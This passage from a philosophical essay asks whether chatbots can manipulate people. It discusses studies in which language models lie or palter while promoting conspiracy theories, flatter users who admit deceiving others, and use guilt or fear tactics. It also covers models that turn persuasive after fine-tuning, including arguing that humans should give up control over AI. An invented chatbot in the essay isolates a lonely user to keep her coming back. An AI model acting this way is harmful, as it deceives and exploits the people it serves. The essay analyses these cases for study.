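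Barnhill then narrows the definition. Manipulation has to succeed, whereas Noggle defined it as an attempt. It also has to work fairly directly on beliefs, desires or emotions, which rules out secretly drugging someone to make them agreeable. She excludes lying and intimidation by listing them as exceptions, and admits that readers may find this ad hoc.

Barnhill's other restriction is that manipulation makes people fall short of ideals in ways that typically don't serve their self-interest, or probably won't in the circumstances. In one invented story, Dick Cheney gets George W. Bush to approve torture and the invasion of Iraq by flattering his image of himself as a man who makes tough decisions. In another, Karl Rove gets the same result by telling Bush that tough-looking decisions will win him re-election. Rove also makes Bush fall short of ideals, because winning an election is a dreadful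 reason to invade a country, yet what he does seems to Barnhill like ordinary political advice. She says "typically" so that she can include a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine. Although the patient benefits in this case, being easily swayed by flirting usually wouldn't serve his interests.

### Whose standard of "faulty"?

The father in the Brazil story makes his daughter feel more guilt than he thinks she should. Mills and, in his early work, Noggle judge a reason or an emotion by the influencer's own standard. On their view, the father would not be manipulating her if he sincerely believed that a dutiful daughter would be racked with guilt. This keeps manipulation parallel to lying, since a person who passes on a false rumour in good faith isn't a liar. It also means philosophers don't have to decide how much guilt is objectively correct.

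Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, which requires the belief, emotion or reason to actually be faulty, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has suggested something similar. The influencer's standard implies that a cult leader who terrifies recruits with visions of hell doesn't manipulate them if he believes terror is the right response, which many people will find hard to accept. But unless an objective standard also requires some bad intention, it could count well-meaning people who are merely wrong as manipulators. Barnhill suspects that we use the word "manipulation" both ways.

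The two standards usually give the same result for people, because most of us know when we are exaggerating how much something matters. They are more likely to give different results for a chatbot, because it isn't clear that a language model has a standard of its own or could know that its reasons were bad. The objective standard requires only comparing the user's state of mind with the facts.

### The same method for truth and error

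Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. The researchers' fact-checking system later classified 91% of the theories as false.

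In the first three experiments, 2,724 people talked to versions of GPT-4o. One version had gone through extra training that removed nearly all its safeguards, and its instructions allowed it to lie. Belief averaged 55 before the conversation. It rose by 13.6 points when this model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between these changes was not statistically significant. The standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. Arguing for the truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the experiment without safeguards, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

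Participants could hardly have told from the style of the conversation whether they were being led toward the conspiracy or away from it. In both experiments where GPT-4o was allowed to lie, they rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger, and the model making them as more collaborative and no more biased than the one arguing against. But across all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the model argued as instructed, participants rated the model arguing against the conspiracy more favourably. On either set of results, how the conversation felt would be an unreliable test.

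The trickery accounts can distinguish the two conversations by the quality of the reasons given. Without safeguards, 26.5% of the model's checkable claims were clearly false when it argued for a conspiracy. Invented evidence about chemtrails is a plain example of what Mills describes as a bad reason disguised as a good one. But 11.8% of the claims were also false in the condition that Costello and colleagues call "debunking", where the model argued against the conspiracies. Someone who stops believing in chemtrails because of a made-up fact has reached the truth through a bad reason, and by an objective version of Mills's standard that is manipulation too.

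The researchers then told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and another conversation corrected its false claims. Belief in the theory fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. That is roughly what Mills would predict, since a disguised bad reason should stop working once somebody removes the disguise. But the correction also gave people new reasons to doubt the theory, so this isn't a clean test of the prediction.

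In the third experiment, GPT-4o had instructions to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It lowered belief by 11.0 points, almost as much as before, but now raised it by only 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for the conspiracy, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. When it did comply, it raised belief 64% as much as the standard model did, although only about 6% of the claims it made for conspiracies were clearly false.

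Costello and colleagues describe what was left as paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. The model could pick suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two true claims side by side to imply a false one. This is the selective reply to the nurse on a larger scale. A fact-checker who checked each claim might find nothing to correct. Mills's phrase about faulty arguments disguised as sound fits paltering well, and so does Noggle's ideal of attending to what is relevant. Barnhill would have to add that a false belief about chemtrails is typically bad for the believer, which is plausible but hardly the reason paltering bothers us.

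The fourth experiment used newer models, again with permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracies even when told to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points. People also drafted a social media post before and after the conversation. The three compliant models raised the share willing to post in favour of the conspiracy by at most nine percentage points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Hearing the case against the theory cut that share by about 24 points. Many of the people whose belief rose may have concluded only that the theory had some truth in it. If it has none, that is still a mistake, but a smaller one than "believe" suggests.

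By the objective standard, the same judgment would apply to a human propagandist who recited the same suggestive facts. By the influencer's standard, a hired speaker who knows the theory is false manipulates the audience, but a sincere believer doesn't. GPT-4o fits neither description very well, although the people who wrote its instructions knew what sort of argument they were asking for.

### Flattery

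People can also acquire faulty beliefs about themselves. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, flattering replies left participants more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. In one of the experiments, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants also rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

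Suppose someone snubs their sister at a family dinner, and a chatbot tells them they were protecting their boundaries. They now believe something false about their own conduct and feel less guilt than they should. On an objective reading of Noggle's account, this is an easy case of manipulation, the reverse of the guilt trip about Brazil. Barnhill says that manipulative flattery works on vanity, gullibility and perhaps insecurity, which we think of as weaknesses, and Cheney in her example needs little besides flattery.

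But her self-interest condition makes this case hard to classify. Bush falls short in the same way in the Rove story, by feeling too little guilt and putting himself first, and Barnhill doesn't count that as manipulation. If the user loses a sister they love, the flattery was against their interests and Barnhill can still call it manipulation. If losing the sister does the user little harm, her definition may not count the flattery as manipulation, because the person harmed is the sister, who wasn't in the conversation. A human friend who always takes your side raises the same difficulty.

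The experiments also measured how confident participants were, but not whether that confidence was justified. Some had presumably been treated badly and were right to stand firm, and a chatbot that told them so did not make their beliefs worse. Human advisers provide a rough standard for judging the models, although humans also flatter each other. Still, the models' extra approval of users who admit to deceiving someone is probably mostly undeserved.

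### Pressure that falls short of coercion

None of this helps much with influence that doesn't change people's beliefs. In their 1986 history of informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but agrees because he finds refusing awkward and wants a better relationship with the doctor. Faden, Beauchamp and King place cases like this between rational persuasion and coercion and call them manipulation. Joel Feinberg similarly ranks ways of getting people to act by how forceful they are, from compulsion to simple requests, with manipulation somewhere towards the gentler end.

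A theory that all manipulation is pressure would leave out Iago, who puts very little pressure on Othello. Most of the philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. But it isn't obvious that all pressure short of coercion is manipulation. Barnhill imagines that you and a stranger grab the same coat at a clearance sale. The stranger glares and says you'll be sorry if you don't let go. You don't really expect violence, but you let go. Barnhill thinks the stranger has intimidated you rather than manipulated you, because manipulation undermines people's resistance, while intimidation overpowers it.

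How much pressure a chatbot can exert depends on what the user would lose by refusing. A patient has reason not to disappoint his doctor, because he will need him again. Most people lose nothing by disappointing a chatbot unless they have become attached to it, in which case even a sulky reply to "goodnight" might be hard to ignore. A chatbot can also draw on other people's power. If the hospital's platform told the ward manager which nurses had turned down shifts, a third polite reminder from the chatbot would carry some of the manager's authority. Accounts of manipulation as pressure cover this case, because on these accounts the pressure depends on what the nurse stands to lose by saying no, whether a person or a program sent the reminder.

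These accounts do not cover the flattered users, who were under no pressure and wanted to come back. They also do not explain what was wrong with the conversations about conspiracies, which participants found collaborative.

### One concept or two

In 1978, in one of the earliest philosophical papers on manipulation, Joel Rudinow covered both families by defining manipulation as a list of alternatives. He first proposed that manipulators use deception, use pressure, or play on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when it is aimed at a weakness that will make the target unable to resist, so his final definition mentions only deception and playing on weaknesses. In his best-known case, Jones is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife tries to seduce him to keep him at home. He accuses her of manipulating him, and she cheerfully admits it. She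 is playing on what she knows he finds hard to resist, without hiding anything or threatening him.

Rudinow's definition covers all the chatbot findings so far. Invented evidence is deception, and flattery plays on a weakness. Paltering is deception if deception includes misleading people with true statements. But the definition doesn't explain why deceiving people and playing on their weaknesses should belong to one concept. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is a hybrid with elements of deception and coercion. That would explain why we find it hard to classify, but some cases seem to involve peer pressure without deception, and others misdirection without pressure.

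On Noggle's mistake account, set out in a 2025 book, trickery and pressure both work by getting the target to make a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty state of mind, while pressure induces akrasia, or weakness of will, which is acting against one's own better judgement. If Irving nags Tonya until she gives in, she may still think that her own plan was better. None of her beliefs need be false and none of her feelings unfitting, but she has made a mistake in choosing as she did. A nurse makes the same kind of mistake if she knows that rest is the sensible option but accepts a shift after the fourth reminder just to make the reminders stop.

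But people sometimes give in to pressure for good reasons. The patient who takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor may have sensibly decided that the relationship matters more than his doubts. In an example from Barnhill, your partner wants to take the family camping and you don't. While you are discussing it, your partner asks the children who wants to go camping, and they cheer. You agree because you don't want to disappoint them, and by then agreeing may be the best thing to do. You have made no mistake and shown no weakness of will, but your partner has manipulated you.

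Barnhill sets this case aside as manipulating a situation rather than a person, and says she has no single account of both. Noggle could make the same distinction, or insist that people who yield to manipulative pressure are usually weaker-willed than they think. Noggle himself writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation that it remains to be seen whether the claim about weakness of will is convincing. For chatbots, the doubtful part of his account matters less than the rest, because conspiracy arguments and flattery both seem to work through faulty states of mind, where the mistake account is strongest. The account would be weaker for a workplace system that made saying yes the nurse's best option.

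### Treating a person as a mechanism

Perhaps no definition of manipulation will work. In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), Shlomo Cohen, a philosopher at Ben-Gurion University, describes an ordinary morning full of manipulations. We set the alarm clock ten minutes fast to hurry ourselves out of bed. Manufacturers add a white pigment to toothpaste that does nothing for teeth but makes the paste look whitening. A parent tells a small girl that dressing quickly will prove she is grown up. Cohen grants that the popular definition of manipulation, as influence that bypasses or subverts reason, covers a surprising number of such cases. But it also covers smiling at a clerk, which is normally no more manipulative than dressing up for an interview. A companion chapter, *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025), argues that rational persuasion and other kinds of influence are often so entangled that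 we can't define manipulation by contrast with persuasion.

Felicia Ackerman suggested in 1995 that manipulation involves many features, such as deceptiveness, pressure and shrewdness, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Cohen develops this into what philosophers call a cluster concept, whose members resemble clear examples to varying degrees. The metaphor of operating a person like a machine unites the cluster. An influence fits the metaphor better if the influencer intends to work on the target in this way, gets into the target's head, exploits psychological vulnerabilities, or isn't open about it. It also fits better if the effects are unwanted, or if the influence is not what we would expect in the situation.

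Hackenburg and colleagues' method of picking replies by their predicted effect is a very good example of the metaphor, because the system treats the listener as something with inputs and outputs. If the model has no intentions, the case lacks one of Cohen's features, but it could still have most of the others.

Cohen's final feature is harder to apply to chatbots than to people. We expect an estate agent to praise the kitchen, but we would be alarmed if a surgeon sold us an operation in the same tone. It isn't settled whether a chatbot that affirms everything we say violates an expectation or does what everyone knows chatbots do. This gives some support to Lachman's claim that we lack words, though we actually lack a shared expectation about chatbots, which we could develop without changing the concept of manipulation.

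A high score on Cohen's features is also only limited evidence that anything is wrong. Cohen argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because so much of it smooths over awkwardness and helps people get on with each other. *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025), a later chapter of the same book, denies that manipulators necessarily disrespect the people they manipulate. So Cohen could count a chatbot's flattery as fairly manipulative but would still need a separate argument that it harmed or wronged the user.

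### Working without a full definition

In a later essay (2022), Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes we needn't agree on a definition of manipulation. We can identify the feature that led someone to call an influence manipulative, and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. A regulator could forbid chatbots to invent deadlines, for instance, without first deciding whether Jones's wife manipulated him.

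Sunstein takes a similar approach to the law. He doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but still proposes a legal right against manipulation. He thinks an approximate definition is good enough if it picks out the forms that governments ought to regulate. One of the first cases in his *Defining Manipulation* (2025) is a social media platform whose AI learns which videos each user will probably click on, to keep them watching. One can ask whether the platform exploits a lack of self-control, and whether the law should allow that, without first settling what manipulation is.

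The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to decide which features to look for, and that choice affects what counts as manipulation. In the Google DeepMind study, which covered Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation by its process, as influence that deliberately circumvents or degrades someone's capacity to reason, whether or not it succeeds or causes further harm. They contrast this with the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

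To measure the process, the researchers counted eight tactics in the model's replies: appealing to guilt, appealing to fear, maligning outsiders, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, making false promises, pressing them to conform, and inventing urgency or scarcity. The list includes both trickery and pressure, much as Rudinow's definition does. The researchers used a second language model, which they had checked against human judgements, to detect the tactics in the conversations about public policy. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the prompt had asked for manipulative techniques, and in 8.8% when the prompt had set the same covert goal but forbidden deception.

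The manipulative prompt produced more than three times as many manipulative replies as the milder one, but it was not reliably more persuasive. On public policy, the model changed people's views more than a set of one-sided information cards did with either prompt, and the two prompts did not differ significantly. On finance, where participants divided money between a safe fund and a risky one, the manipulative prompt was better at strengthening preferences people already had, but not at reversing them. On health, where participants chose between two invented food supplements, the manipulative prompt reversed more preferences, while the milder prompt did worse than the cards at strengthening existing ones.

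The tactics themselves also had mixed results. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it cast doubt on their surroundings or maligned outsiders. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did afterwards, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. But they don't support estimating a chatbot's influence by counting its manipulative remarks.

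How serious a problem this is for a theory of manipulation depends on whether the theory counts failed attempts. By Noggle's 1996 definition, an appeal to guilt that annoys the listener and changes nothing is still manipulative action, so the 30.3% figure is meaningful. For Barnhill it would be only an attempt, and the study's count would be little evidence of how often the model manipulated anyone. Her two stories about the father raise a further doubt, because a count of appeals to guilt can't separate the guilt trip about Brazil from the deserved talking-to about embezzlement unless whoever does the counting also judges how much guilt is warranted. Similarly, an accurate description of a frightening policy could look like a fear appeal.

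The list also omits flattery and the selective use of true facts. A model could tell someone they handled a quarrel perfectly, or argue for chemtrails using only accurate statements, and still score close to zero.

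## Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Iago, Irving and Gorin's politician all want something from the people they influence, but a chatbot can come to behave in ways that look manipulative without anyone wanting it to.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot only on whether users come back the next day. Training makes the replies that lead to return visits more likely. Remarks about friends make no difference to most users, but lonely users return more often after reading that their friends don't understand them, so the model learns to tell this to people who sound lonely. Nobody at the company asked for this or knows about it. Dana, who has just moved to a new city, mentions to the chatbot that an old friend forgot her birthday. It replies that her friends don't really understand her. Her friends do understand her, and the one who forgot was in hospital that week. Dana stops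 ringing her friends and talks to the chatbot most evenings instead.

If a helpline worker who earned a bonus for repeat callers had told Dana this on purpose, nearly everyone would call it manipulation. The chatbot's reply has the same words and the same effect. An account that requires an intention to manipulate may therefore cover the helpline worker but miss the chatbot. The strongest claim that AI manipulation is new depends on existing accounts failing in this way.

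### People who don't mean to manipulate

Human manipulators often don't think of themselves as manipulating anyone. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator must intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how, but need not be aware of an intent to manipulate, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) summarise her view in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. On this view, Irving would be manipulating Tonya if he wanted her to change her plans so badly that he sulked and flattered her without ever considering how he was treating her.

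Kate Manne loosens the requirement in another way. In her example, a woman gives extravagant presents to relatives who have neglected her, and the presents make them feel guilty. The woman isn't consciously trying to make them feel guilty, and she might sincerely say that she is just being generous, but Manne thinks she can still be manipulating them. Perhaps the woman has an intention that she hides from herself, in which case manipulation still requires an intention, though not a conscious one. Or perhaps it is enough that her resentment shapes what she does. Either way, the presents come from a person with feelings and motives, and it is doubtful that the chatbot's remark comes from anything similar.

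Baron's argument applies more easily to the company than to the chatbot. The company intended users to return, and it set up a training process that would reinforce whatever brought them back. Recklessness usually means taking a known risk, so a lot depends on what the company knew. It could hardly claim complete ignorance today, because published experiments have found that flattery makes people more eager to use a chatbot again. If it never checked what its chatbot was telling lonely people, Baron could reasonably say that the company manipulated Dana.

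But suppose the company tested the model for months and found no problem, because none of its testers was lonely. Nobody was reckless, so we can no longer use Baron's argument to identify a manipulator, although Dana reads the same sentence and drops the same friends. Carelessness by designers probably explains many real cases, but it can't be the whole explanation if we think Dana was manipulated however good the testing was.

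### Keeping the intention, or replacing it

One could accept that nobody manipulated Dana. Renzo, who thinks that manipulation has to be intentional, would presumably agree. Dana might still have a claim to compensation. A company that sells contaminated food can owe its customers compensation even if it didn't mean to poison them.

There is also a good reason to require an intention. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a post by Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson on Cardiff University's blog, gives an example. Daniel has been sober for three months and has left a relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner and suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger has affected Daniel's desires in a way that bypasses his reasoning, but plainly hasn't manipulated him. A definition that drops intention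 without replacing it will count the stranger as a manipulator.

Pepp and colleagues think a system without intentions can manipulate people if its behaviour tends to influence them in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if this tendency helps explain why the behaviour occurs. They imagine an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to suggest videos that will interest people, measuring interest by viewing time. The algorithm ends up showing Americans far-right videos that urge insurrection, next to advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise with the videos, while others find them repulsive but can't stop watching. The engineer didn't expect this, but the algorithm shows the videos partly because they keep people watching. The stranger's face, by contrast, doesn't look the way it does because of its effect on Daniel.

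Biologists often use explanations of this form. Some orchids look like female wasps because males that try to mate with them spread the pollen. No orchid intends to deceive a wasp, but the resemblance exists because it deceives wasps. Similarly, the chatbot produced its remark to Dana because remarks like it had brought other lonely people back.

This account is weaker on bypassing. Unlike Daniel, who reacts to a face, Dana thinks about the chatbot's remark, remembers other occasions when her friends let her down, and concludes that the chatbot has a point. Pepp and colleagues would need to count this as subverting her reasoning and then explain what subversion is, as philosophers who write about human manipulators also must.

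Pepp and colleagues insist that algorithms literally manipulate people. A more cautious option is to say that the chatbot's influence is only like manipulation. Klenk cites Sven Nyholm, a philosopher of technology, in connection with the idea that we might speak as if generative AI manipulates. On such a view, the chatbot produces the same sort of result as a manipulator, but there is nobody in it to blame.

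The choice between these two descriptions makes little difference for many purposes. Pepp and colleagues want companies to take precautions before releasing such algorithms, whatever particular engineers intended, and someone who prefers the term "manipulation-like influence" can want the same. The choice matters when a law or company policy forbids "manipulation", because Dana's complaint may then depend on whether the rule covers influence that only resembles manipulation.

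### Indifference to reasons

Klenk agrees that machines can manipulate but defines manipulation by a lack of concern for reasons. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he takes persuasion to aim at changes that people make because they appreciate the reasons for them. Even coercers care about reasons in a way, since a threat works by giving the victim an excellent reason to comply. Manipulators use whatever works. They will give good arguments if those work, as they do for Gorin's politician, but not because the arguments are good.

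A method of influence "reveals reasons", in Klenk's sense, if it makes people more likely to act, think or feel as their reasons support, and to do so because they recognise those reasons. Pictures and displays of emotion can reveal reasons, as arguments can. In one of Klenk's examples, a marketer puts up a poster about the actual benefits of a new medicine. The marketer may not care what happens to the people who read it, but the poster isn't manipulative. A school cafeteria manager who puts the salad where children will reach for it cares about their health but isn't trying to show them why salad is good for them. Klenk counts this as manipulation, though possibly a harmless kind. He also thinks that parents often manipulate small children legitimately, and that this becomes less acceptable as the children get better at responding to reasons.

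Klenk also uses the cafeteria example against Noggle's early account, on which manipulators try to make people fall short of some ideal. The manager is trying to get the children to eat salad, and giving them bad grounds for eating it is at most a side effect. Similarly, few fraudsters deceive people just for the sake of it, and most would be just as happy if the victim sent the money for some other reason.

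Klenk has stated the account in several ways. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he says that an influence is manipulative if it fails either of two conditions. The first is that the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. The second is that the method, if chosen, would reveal reasons. The second condition seems too strict, because a teacher who tries hard to explain something but only confuses the class would fail it. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, avoids this problem by defining manipulation as influence that has a goal, but where the purpose of revealing reasons doesn't explain the choice of method. The confusing teacher isn't manipulative under this definition, since that purpose does explain why she taught as she did.

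In one earlier version of his account, Klenk required the manipulator to use a means of influence intentionally, which would exclude most software. He now says that the manipulator's "goal" can be a function rather than an intention. A video site's "watch next" suggestions have the function of keeping people watching, and this explains why the site makes them, even if nobody intended any particular person to watch an extremist video. Klenk makes the same point about Facebook, whose former president Sean Parker said that its creators knew they were exploiting a weakness in human psychology. Even there, Klenk thinks the connection between anyone's intention and the effect on one user is tenuous, while the function of the design is fairly clear.

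In Dana's case, the remark functions to bring lonely users back. Training would have favoured it whether it was true or false, as long as users returned. On Klenk's account, the remark therefore counts as manipulation without our having to attribute any state of mind to the chatbot. His term "indifference" is slightly misleading because it suggests a callous attitude, when he means only that a certain kind of explanation is absent. He compares manipulation with what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech produced without regard for its truth.

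Klenk's account also covers more cases than Pepp and colleagues' account does. Suppose Dana's friends really do neglect her, and the chatbot points this out with accurate examples from her own messages. It is hard to argue that this bypasses her reasoning. But Klenk would still call it manipulation if the chatbot chose the examples only because they would bring her back. In early 2024, he wrote that developers might in future fine-tune systems to influence people effectively. By 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had built a system that picked replies by their predicted effect.

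### Does approval make every answer manipulative?

Klenk's account may count too much as manipulation. People's approval during training helps explain why most chatbots give one answer rather than another. A clear explanation of how to fill in a tax form therefore has the same kind of origin as the remark to Dana. If that origin makes the remark manipulative, it seems to make the tax advice manipulative too, along with nearly everything else a chatbot writes. Klenk concedes that generative AI might count as "necessarily manipulative", and that this would blur the boundary between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

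The best reply is to ask why people approved. If the explanation of the tax form had been wrong, at least some raters would have noticed and marked it down. Training therefore favoured it partly because it succeeded in showing people what to write in each box. Whether Dana's friends understand her had no such effect on training. Klenk suggests a test along these lines, comparing the system's actual output with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons to this particular user. With that aim, the tax advice would have been much the same, but the system might have asked Dana whether anything had happened to her friend.

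On this reply, whether a system manipulates depends on how well the raters can judge its answers. Many people can check a recipe but few can check a claim about drug interactions, and raters who can't check an answer may reward it for sounding confident. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this could be why language models often seem authoritative even when they are wrong. On Klenk's account, there would then be more manipulation in medical chats than in chats about cooking, which seems reasonable.

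But the reply creates a difficulty over Gorin's politician. She too uses good arguments because her audience can recognise them, and she would have needed others if they had been bad. If that means the tax advice isn't manipulative, it seems to mean that she isn't either, yet Klenk wants to say that she manipulates the voters. He answers that manipulators never value revealing reasons for its own sake. Perhaps the developers of an ordinary chatbot do value it, and use approval as a rough measure of whether answers are good, whereas the politician wants only the votes. That would separate the two cases, but it would also mean that an answer's function depends partly on what the developers were trying to achieve, so human intentions would still matter indirectly. Dana's company wanted return visits and was not using them to measure anything else, so the remark counts as manipulation either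 way.

### Starting from the person influenced

Another approach is to ask first what makes someone a victim of manipulation, and consider the manipulator later. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk proposes that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. He tests this with variations on *Othello*. If a bad dream or the onset of insanity had convinced Othello that Desdemona was unfaithful, his behaviour would have been tragic but not manipulated. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello could still complain about how he came to believe it. If Iago had turned out to be a cyborg, the same thing would have been wrong with Othello's beliefs.

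Dana is in the same position as the Othello with the cyborg. She could say that something wronged her as she reached her conclusion about her friends, without needing a theory of machine minds. According to Klenk, the injustice can be small, so the approach can also cover trivial cases such as flirting.

But it does have to be an injustice, and we have to find one in Dana's case. In Othello's case, Klenk says the injustice is Iago's manipulative influence. Saying the same about the chatbot would assume what we are trying to establish, unless we have already accepted the indifference account. A critic who thinks that only people can commit injustices will look to the company. If the company tested the chatbot carefully, the critic may find no injustice there and conclude that Dana was unlucky. Klenk replies that technology can enable an injustice without being an agent. Perhaps people who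 confide in a product presented as a sympathetic listener are entitled to replies that take some account of the truth. That seems plausible, but it needs its own argument.

### Definitions built for AI systems

AI researchers don't know how to measure intention, which has given them a practical reason to avoid the question. *Alignment of Language Agents*, a DeepMind paper by Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), takes its approach from the study of animal signals, where biologists can call a signal deceptive without claiming that the animal intends to create a false belief. The paper calls a system's communication manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the system, and does so for any of three reasons: the communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation, it gave them a faulty mental state, or the system may make the person worse off if they don't do what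 it says.

A response "benefits" the system, in this technical sense, if it counts as success under the system's training objective. Dana's return visits count as success, and her belief about her friends is false, so the remark is manipulative by this definition. If the chatbot also told her the wrong opening hours for a museum, and this didn't affect whether she came back, that would be a simple error. Kenton and colleagues value this distinction because developers can't prevent every error but can change what they reward.

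Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition is broad. It covers frightening pictures of what smoking does to the body, and perhaps jokes and plot twists that briefly mislead an audience. They prefer to identify all such cases first and then decide which are wrong. But the definition may be too narrow in one respect. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models learn from novels and internet text that contain many manipulative people. A model could reproduce a guilt trip just because such passages are common in its training data. Because the model would gain nothing from the reader's guilt, Kenton and colleagues would count the guilt trip as an error rather than manipulation, although it might feel no different to the reader.

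Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation could use and find problems with each. They don't settle on one definition.

One is incentive. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what. If a path leads from the system's actions to its reward through a person's beliefs or feelings, the system has an incentive to change them. In Dana's case, the path runs from the remark to her loneliness to her next visit. Longer time horizons create more of these paths, since a system can't make someone dependent on it in a single reply but might over many weeks. However, a system that has an incentive may never learn to act on it in training.

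Carroll and colleagues therefore consider intent, which they define by behaviour. A system intends something if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. If the system changes its behaviour when the old behaviour stops working, that is evidence of intent. Dana's chatbot gives a mixed result on this test. If lonely users had come back more often after being encouraged to ring their friends, training would have produced that encouragement instead. But the finished model may go on making its remark to everyone who sounds lonely, whether or not it works on them. In that case only the training adapts to people, and it ended before Dana arrived. If the chatbot instead responded to Dana's defence of her friends by looking for another way to keep her talking, it would be much closer to having an intention in the ordinary sense. Many current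 models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a plan there to separate Dana from her friends would be strong evidence of intent.

Carroll and colleagues argue that a definition of manipulation that left out intent, which is hard to measure, would include accidents. A model that tries out replies during training might make the remark to Dana once, by chance, and never again. Even if the remark was covert and harmful and happened to earn a reward, "manipulation" seems too strong a word for it.

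The two remaining features are covertness and harm. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert, so their view faces the objection about open guilt trips. They also find it unclear what Dana would have to be unaware of. She knows that she is talking to a machine, but not what the company trained it to achieve. Measuring harm would require comparing how she is now with how she would have been without the chatbot. That comparison is difficult because she was already lonely, and people who move to a new city often lose touch with old friends.

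### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Dana's chatbot is invented, but real models use persuasive techniques without being told to, and they do so in nearly every reply if giving reasons counts as persuasion. For *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations in which five models answered everyday questions from Reddit. When the models had no instruction to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63% of popular human answers to the same questions.

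The most common technique, by a language model's count, was the appeal to logic, in 69% of replies, so this isn't evidence that chatbots manipulate nearly everybody. Human answers used negative emotions more, and only humans made threats. The models were warmer in conversations about mental health. Encouragement appeared in 53% of those replies, against 20% overall, and affirmation and "alliance building" also became more common. Someone like Dana would probably meet this style. It can be exactly what a lonely person needs, and whether it is manipulative depends on what produced it.

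*Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training could produce unwanted persuasion as a side effect. The study used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and 600 claims ranging from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories and incitements to serious crime. A simulated user expressed disbelief in a claim, and the model replied without any instruction to persuade. Another language model then judged whether the reply tried to persuade the user that the claim was true.

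The researchers first altered the model's internal activity while it was running, to push it towards traits such as sycophancy or "evil". The model displayed the traits but did not reliably attempt more persuasion. Even an alteration based on examples of persuasion made no consistent difference.

After further training on examples of an evil persona, the model argued for conspiracy theories in 70% of cases, up from 23%, and for plainly harmful acts in 82%, up from none. It argued for harmless facts in only 6% of cases, down from 91%. These changes are perhaps unsurprising given the training examples.

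The other training set is closer to Dana's case because it contained nothing sinister. It had about a thousand arguments on uncontroversial topics, and the researchers had removed every argument written to deceive. After training on it, the model nevertheless argued for conspiracy theories in 59% of cases, up from 23%. It tried to persuade people that humans should give up control over AI in 33% of cases, up from 25%. It argued for plainly harmful claims in only 4% of cases, up from zero. However, in one of these cases the user had said that kidnapping and torture were wrong, and the model disagreed and suggested that extreme measures might sometimes be necessary.

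These results come from one small model and one set of persuasive arguments, and no human checked the judging model's decisions. The test also missed any attempt to argue *against* a claim, so the trained model may have become more argumentative in general, not specifically more likely to promote conspiracies. The test measured attempts to persuade, not whether they would have changed anyone's mind. Still, the results support the premise of the invented case, that a developer can train a model for something harmless and get persuasion that nobody wanted.

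Some accounts of manipulation treat this model differently from Dana's chatbot. The researchers trained it to imitate arguments and never rewarded it for convincing anyone. Kenton and colleagues would have to call its arguments errors, because the model wouldn't benefit, in the sense they require, if a user came to believe in a conspiracy. Pepp and colleagues would also hesitate to call the arguments manipulative, because the arguments' effect on users doesn't help explain why the model produces them. Klenk's account doesn't clearly settle the case until someone specifies what function the arguments have. Intention-free accounts best fit influence that a system has learned because it works on people, as Dana's chatbot did.

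### Purpose and effect in European law

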